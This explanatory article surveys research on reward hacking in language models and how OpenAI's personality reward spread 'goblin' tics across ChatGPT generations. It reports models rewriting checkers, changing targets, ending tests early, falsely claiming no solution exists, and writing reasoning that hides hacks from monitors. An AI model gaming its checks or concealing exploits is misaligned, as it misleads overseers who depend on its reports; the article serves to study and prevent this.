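On the puzzle above, Qwen2.5-3B tried three expressions and got 29, 163 and 175. It treated 175 as the closest it could get, although 29 is much closer, and changed the target from 57 to 175. This exploit differs little from an honest failure, because the model writes out the target in every answer and only has to write a different number. That may be why it could find the exploit unaided.

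### 187 bad examples in 15,599

The researchers then took the six models that hadn't hacked and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. o4-mini occasionally rewrote the checker when it couldn't find an answer, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Following common practice, the researchers kept every solution that passed the test, which removed honest failures but kept the hacks. Of the 15,599 remaining solutions, 187 (about 1.2%) were hacks.

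The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but most learned to hack within 100 steps. Hacking rates peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely token, and 85% of the time when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

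Discovery probably took only a few of those 100 steps. If each step covered 32 puzzles with eight answers to each, the model wrote 256 answers per step. With hacks at the same rate as in its fine-tuning data, about three of those answers would be hacks. At a tenth of that rate, the model would write one hack every three or four steps. Amplification would then account for nearly all the delay, as in the test-overwriting runs.

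The best evidence that the 187 hacks were responsible comes from Qwen2.5-7B. It didn't hack when the researchers trained it directly, but it did after they fine-tuned it on all 15,599 solutions, including the hacks. When they removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. With the hacks left in, the model solved fewer puzzles honestly as hacking spread, so the exploit replaced correct answers as well as failures.

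The researchers also left the hacks in the data and reduced the reward for each hack by 25%, 50% or 75%. All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. Wong and colleagues had found that penalties of half the correctness reward were too small. The results may differ because honest attempts succeeded at different rates. With the smallest penalty, a hack on the number puzzle still earns a reward of 0.75, but a model that solves 78% of puzzles honestly averages slightly more. Honest attempts at the LeetCode problems succeeded far less often, so a penalised hack could still earn more on average.

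Adding a prompt sentence that forbade editing the tests also reduced hacking, but it greatly lowered honest success, which stabilised near 40% with a mild version of the sentence and fell to zero with a strict one.

Cleaning the data requires a reliable check of each solution once, while a penalty requires a detector throughout training. Both are easy in this task because comparing the returned files with the originals reveals every hack. In most programming work, a model has legitimate reasons to edit files, so a changed file would be weaker evidence of a hack.

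### How many examples it takes

The researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. The table shows the approximate hacking rates at which three 3-billion-parameter models settled during reinforcement learning.

| Hacks in the fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 200 or 400 (10% or 20%) | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

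In all three models, hacking started latest with the 5% data. For Llama, the dose changed only the timing.

*Countdown-Code* attributes the effect to the share of hacks in the data. It contrasts this with the finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size. But the dataset in this experiment had a fixed size, so the number of hacks and their share rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

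Llama-3.2-3B trained on 187 hacks in the full dataset and stayed below 20%, but it trained on only 100 in the small one and reached about 80%. The share of hacks in the dataset therefore seems to matter more than their number. Another possible reason is that the small dataset also had far fewer correct solutions. If the model began reinforcement learning with weaker honest skills, it would have produced fewer correct solutions to compete with the exploit.

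Fine-tuning may even have made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to hack. It hacked in about 60% of its answers after direct training with no examples, but in about 19% after fine-tuning on 100 hacks and 1,900 correct solutions. The correct solutions may have encouraged honest answers more than the hacks encouraged the exploit.

### The examples also supplied the method

In the final test, with sampling turned off, every hack by Qwen2.5-7B changed the checker, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned without examples, changed the target in all of its hacks. On the puzzle with target 57, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that an exhaustive search had found no valid solution, although one exists, and then made the checker return True.

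The two models differ in size, so the comparison isn't controlled. But Qwen2.5-7B didn't hack at all without the examples, so they are the likely source of its method.

The hacking also spread to a different task. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models a few tests, hid the rest and looked for programs that simply returned the expected outputs. Among Qwen2.5-7B's answers that passed the visible tests, the share of these hacks rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzle. A language model classified the answers, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. Fine-tuning on hacks can therefore make a model more likely to find other exploits, which a search for the original trick would miss.

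### Hints in the prompt

An example trains a model to write an exploit by showing it how, while a hint only describes the exploit. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested hints at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. They used open models to reproduce an earlier experiment by Anthropic.

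Golechha and colleagues trained their models on programming contest problems with the same three kinds of loophole that Beigi and colleagues used: the always-equal object, the early exit and the added file that changes the test report. The problems were so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% of them. Training therefore had almost no honest solutions to reinforce instead of the exploits, and Golechha and colleagues found that moving to these harder problems made hacking more consistent.

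Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion), each with three strengths of KL penalty. The prompt described the three exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most settings. In a wider set of runs with the larger Olmo model, a weaker penalty led to faster hacking, and detailed descriptions in English induced hacking more reliably than the other kinds of hint.

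They also tried six endings to the prompt with the smaller Olmo model, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with every ending, and soonest when the prompt encouraged hacking. Forbidding an exploit presumably makes the model try it less often, but describing the exploit in the same prompt makes it far easier to find. If the model still tries the exploit occasionally and succeeds, it gets the same reward as if the prompt had allowed it.

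### Documents without hints

In a second set of runs, Golechha and colleagues removed the hints and put the information into earlier training instead. They generated about 70,000 documents describing the exploits, including made-up news articles, research papers and blog posts. After training on these and then on ordinary instructions, each model went through reinforcement learning twice, with a prompt that didn't mention exploits.

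Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either. All four learned to hack when they had both the documents and the hints, a combination the researchers tested because of a configuration error.

The difference might come from when the models were trained on the documents, rather than from the model family. Olmo's training on the documents came before any training to act as an assistant, while GPT-OSS's came after OpenAI had finished training the models. OpenAI's training might have made GPT-OSS less likely to try exploits, or the documents might have less effect on a finished model.

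### Knowing an exploit and trying it

Golechha and colleagues also measured the documents' effect before reinforcement learning began. In answers to general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. On programming problems without hints, the models trained on the documents used the exploits extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

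Training cannot amplify an exploit that the model never writes, even if the model can explain it. The documents seem to have mattered because they changed how often the model used the exploit from almost never to very rarely.

Two very low exploit rates can affect training very differently. At 256 answers per step, an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once every 39 steps, and one with a probability of one in a million appears about once every 3,900. A test of 1,000 answers would probably find neither. Such a difference could explain why Olmo learned from the documents and GPT-OSS didn't, but nobody has measured the rates precisely enough to tell.

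The training settings also suggest that discovery was the bottleneck. To get the document-trained models to hack, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger GRPO groups and a higher upper clipping limit than in the runs with hints. Larger groups give a rare exploit more chances to appear, and a higher limit lets its probability grow further on each batch.

### Four more models

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how exploits spread between cooperating AI agents, but they first trained single models. They used the same three exploits, a similar set of about 49,000 documents and four other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four learned to hack within 500 steps, even though the prompt did not mention exploits.

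One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, which had resisted the hacks in the number-puzzle data, so its resistance evidently wasn't general. Because the tasks and the kind of earlier training were both different, it isn't clear what made the model vulnerable this time.

The documents stated that using each exploit they described was misaligned behaviour, but the models learned to use the exploits anyway. A developer who adds warnings about reward hacking to a model's training data could therefore also be giving the model the information it needs to exploit its reward, at least if the warnings describe exploits that work in the model's training environment.

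Hu and colleagues also checked whether documents or reinforcement learning alone would be enough. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B that had only one of the two rarely passed even the faulty tests. So the documents made the exploits easier to find, which allowed reinforcement learning to make them common. A much longer run might have found the exploits without the documents.

The documents described all three exploits, and the models settled on different ones. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a file that changed the test report. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also ended the test process early, but it started doing so later in training and did it less often. Describing several exploits apparently lets a model's own tendencies influence its choice more than o4-mini's demonstrations did.

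When Hu and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt instead, prohibiting them delayed hacking and made it somewhat less common, but didn't prevent it. The prohibitions also changed the models' reasoning. According to a language-model judge, the two Qwen models then wrote reasoning that hid nearly all their hacks or presented them as legitimate. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B sometimes described ending the tests early as a way to prevent reward hacking, even though it identified the same trick as a hack in a factual quiz. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many of these hacks.

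Golechha and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with a stronger KL penalty, in a small number of runs. The model reasoned about solving the problem and then submitted a hack. They also tested models that had learned to hack for wider misalignment. They found serious cases, such as framing a colleague, on some tests, but no consistent increase across all of them.

### A larger model and approving documents

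Most of these models are small by current standards. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. One document begins with the boat in CoastRunners and then describes finding exploits as a foundation of trustworthy AI.

The training problems had deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail, and the prompt contained hints about the exploits. Some runs never learned to hack without the documents, but nearly every run with them was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. In both settings, the runs that learned to hack ended with a hacking rate close to 100%.

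Jose and Stastny point out that the documents supplied both facts about the exploits and a favourable view of them. The prompt already contained the facts, so the favourable view may account for much of the extra speed. If so, documents can make a model more willing to try an exploit it already knows. But the experiment had no version with neutral documents, and an honest program could not earn the reward in this task.

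### Rare exploits among common bugs

A test shown in the prompt is also a hint, because a model can write the expected output into its program. In one of their environments, Deng and colleagues showed the models example tests for 950 LeetCode problems and gave full reward to any program that passed them. Most of the wrong programs that passed were ordinary failed attempts. Programs with the outputs written in were much rarer, but they came to dominate training.

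Deng and colleagues used their simulator to estimate how much rewarding a wrong program on one problem increased hacking on others. The highest-ranked problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. Their example program for it returns a fixed number for each of three grid sizes and 0 for nearly everything else. The same approach works on any problem with visible tests, which is consistent with the one-off MBPP errors not spreading.

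It also means that the overall share of wrong answers that pass is a poor guide to which exploits will spread. A designer would need to estimate each exploit's starting rate separately, which takes many samples when the exploit is rare. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, 100,000 samples would contain about ten examples, enough to estimate its rate to within roughly a factor of two. A 400-step training run with 256 answers per step produces about 100,000 answers in total. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same model and settings began hacking at different times, so even an exact starting rate wouldn't predict exactly when an exploit would take over.

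## How a personality reward spread goblins through ChatGPT models

Developers often train a new language model partly on an older model's answers. A habit that reinforcement learning rewarded in the older model can therefore become more common in the new one before the new one's own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which several generations of ChatGPT models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

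In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became even more common. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation".

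### Tracing the reward

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as any other ChatGPT response.

The prompt could explain some of this difference. To check whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, are more likely to produce goblins and might also earn high scores for other reasons. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood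 out. It tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the average size of the advantage. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21). If the words made no difference to the reward and the datasets were independent, the reward would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. Checking several reward signals makes a chance result more likely, but the figures from ChatGPT had already pointed to Nerdy.

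### How a small advantage adds up

In the test-overwriting runs, a rare exploit earned 3 points more than an honest failure. The goblins were probably a fairly common behaviour with a small advantage. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1, a goblin adds 0.04 on average, and other differences between answers give the scores a standard deviation of 0.2. An answer with a goblin would then beat one without about 56% of the time. Someone reading a few pairs would hardly notice a pattern, but after 100 goblin answers the average advantage would be twice its standard error.

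If mentions grew by 1% with each update, they would rise by 175% in about 100 updates. A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent this. With β at 0.04, if one answer earns 0.04 more reward than another, the odds of the first over the second are still about 2.7 times higher under the optimal policy than under the original model. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its training algorithm or its penalty.

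Goblins probably appeared often enough in training for the reward to reinforce them. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and if even one Nerdy answer in 200 mentioned a goblin, a batch of 256 would contain about one on average. Little in training probably discouraged the habit, since a goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong. OpenAI contrasts the habit with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden change in a training metric.

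### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03% of answers without it.

Shared parameters could produce this pattern if part of each update raises the sampled word's logit in every context, as Tomihari's results suggest. Adding 1.1 to a rare word's logit roughly triples its probability, however rare it was.

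The ratio between the two conditions also stays the same if goblin mentions grow by the same proportion in both. If mentions grew this way throughout training, the 78-fold difference came mostly from the Nerdy prompt or from earlier training. The difference helped OpenAI find the reward, but it doesn't measure how much the reward increased goblin mentions. OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether something else was encouraging goblin mentions in both conditions.

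*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the habit spreads in small models. It used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, with thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins, and kept the system prompt fixed during each training run. Models trained under a persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that same prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between these two rates was about 62 percentage points. The habit spread much further when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

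To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences all its other personas. The effects of training would then spread widely if it changed the default, but not if it took place under a very different persona. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default.

The 0.4% can be consistent with OpenAI's result because OpenAI measured relative growth. If an untrained model mentioned goblins in 0.01% of ordinary answers, 0.4% would be a 40-fold increase. Earlier training also affects how far the habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, mentions under other prompts reached 46%. Further training under a persona raised that by about 22 points, to 68%. ChatGPT's ordinary answers already mentioned goblins sometimes by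 GPT-5.1, which may have helped the effects of later Nerdy training spread.

Zhao and colleagues also found that an exploit learned through GRPO under one prompt can appear under another. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the test-overwriting loophole, using a prompt that described an expert programmer. The model hacked in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to hack. All the problems were of the same kind, so the result is not evidence that the exploit spreads between tasks.

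To prevent the hacking, Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty calculated on answers written without a system prompt. It cut hacking to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty with the same coefficient also stopped the hacking but lost much of that gain. The researchers suggest that their penalty makes the exploit less likely in every context, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to sample it.

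### From one model to the next

Goblins also spread through training data. Reinforcement learning made them more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI then used some model-generated answers for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

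The hacks in the number-puzzle data came from a different model, and a replay buffer recycles a model's successes within one run. Here, one generation's habit could raise the starting rate of the next. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the rate of goblin mentions by m in each generation. A share s of the next model's fine-tuning answers comes from the trained model, and the rest mention goblins at the original rate. In multiples of the original rate,

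next rate = m × (s × previous rate + 1 − s)

The table uses m = 2.75, which corresponds to a rise of 175%.

| Share of reused answers | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 20% | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

If m × s is below 1, the rate levels off. If it is above 1, which here means that more than 36% of the answers are reused, the rate keeps growing until goblins are too common for simple multiplication to apply. The same modest reward can therefore have a limited or runaway effect, depending on how much data the developers reuse.

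The calculation assumes that each model starts without the habit and that fine-tuning reproduces the habit at the rate found in the training data. OpenAI doesn't say whether the later models started from an earlier model's weights. If so, they would have inherited the habit directly.

Reused answers can also keep a habit going after the reward is removed. With m = 1 and half the answers reused, a rate of 8.5 would fall to 4.7 in the next generation and 2.9 in the one after. Filtering the goblins out of the reused answers would remove this source at once.

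OpenAI says reused outputs can also spread a habit through preference data, which is used to train a model to favour one answer over another. If a language model chooses the preferred answers, its biases can add to the effect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods that train models on their own outputs or judgments, describes how models favour their own text and how training on their own scores amplifies this preference. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model scored the Nerdy answers.

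### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the personality was retired, but this doesn't show that the model itself had become less likely to mention them. If former Nerdy users began to see goblins only as often as other users did, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model's weights.

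GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which tells the model not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

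The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the reuse of data, but the Nerdy reward may also have influenced part of GPT-5.5's training, so the rise alone can't separate the two effects. OpenAI doesn't say how much data was reused or estimate how much each effect contributed. Four training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the reused answers, could have provided that estimate.

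### What goblins reveal about exploits

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, connects the case to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. It argues that a reward and shared parameters were enough to spread the goblins, without any planning or strategic reasoning. It also argues that people noticed the habit only because it was a single searchable word, so habits in formatting or tool use probably spread this way much more often than the known cases suggest.

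The first argument is sound, although the reused data probably helped too. The second is plausible, but nobody has counted the hidden cases. The essay also describes the fix as asking the model nicely to stop, which leaves out the changes to the reward and the data.

The habit is useful for studying the mechanism because it is harmless. Researchers can count a word exactly, in training and in use, without judging whether the model meant to cheat. But the case is weak evidence about how easily harmful exploits spread. A mention of a goblin takes only a word or two and fits into almost any answer, while many exploits need a sequence of correct steps on a particular kind of task. Harmful exploits are also more likely to lower other scores or trigger a penalty.

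### Other verbal habits

Before the goblins appeared, researchers suspected that training was spreading favourite words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) links word overuse to learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises evidence that model architecture and training text don't explain the overuse of words such as "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the human-feedback explanation to sentences of the form "not X but Y". It argues by analogy with single words and doesn't compare models before and after preference training.

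Removing a model's well-known habits doesn't necessarily remove the others. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used familiar signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers did, but descriptions of what something is not were 12 times as common in its writing. Developers may have suppressed the habits that people complained about, though counting habits in finished text can't establish the cause.

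Swearing is a newer habit. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports on a study by the analyst firm Vals, which found that models trained after July 2026 swear more, almost always in their written reasoning. Attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% of all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the study, suspects training on harder tasks is responsible but doesn't fully understand the cause.

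Reinforcement learning may not discourage swearing, despite the low success rate. Models may swear mostly on problems where every attempt in a group fails, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The comparison that OpenAI used for the goblins would show whether training favours swearing or has no effect on it.
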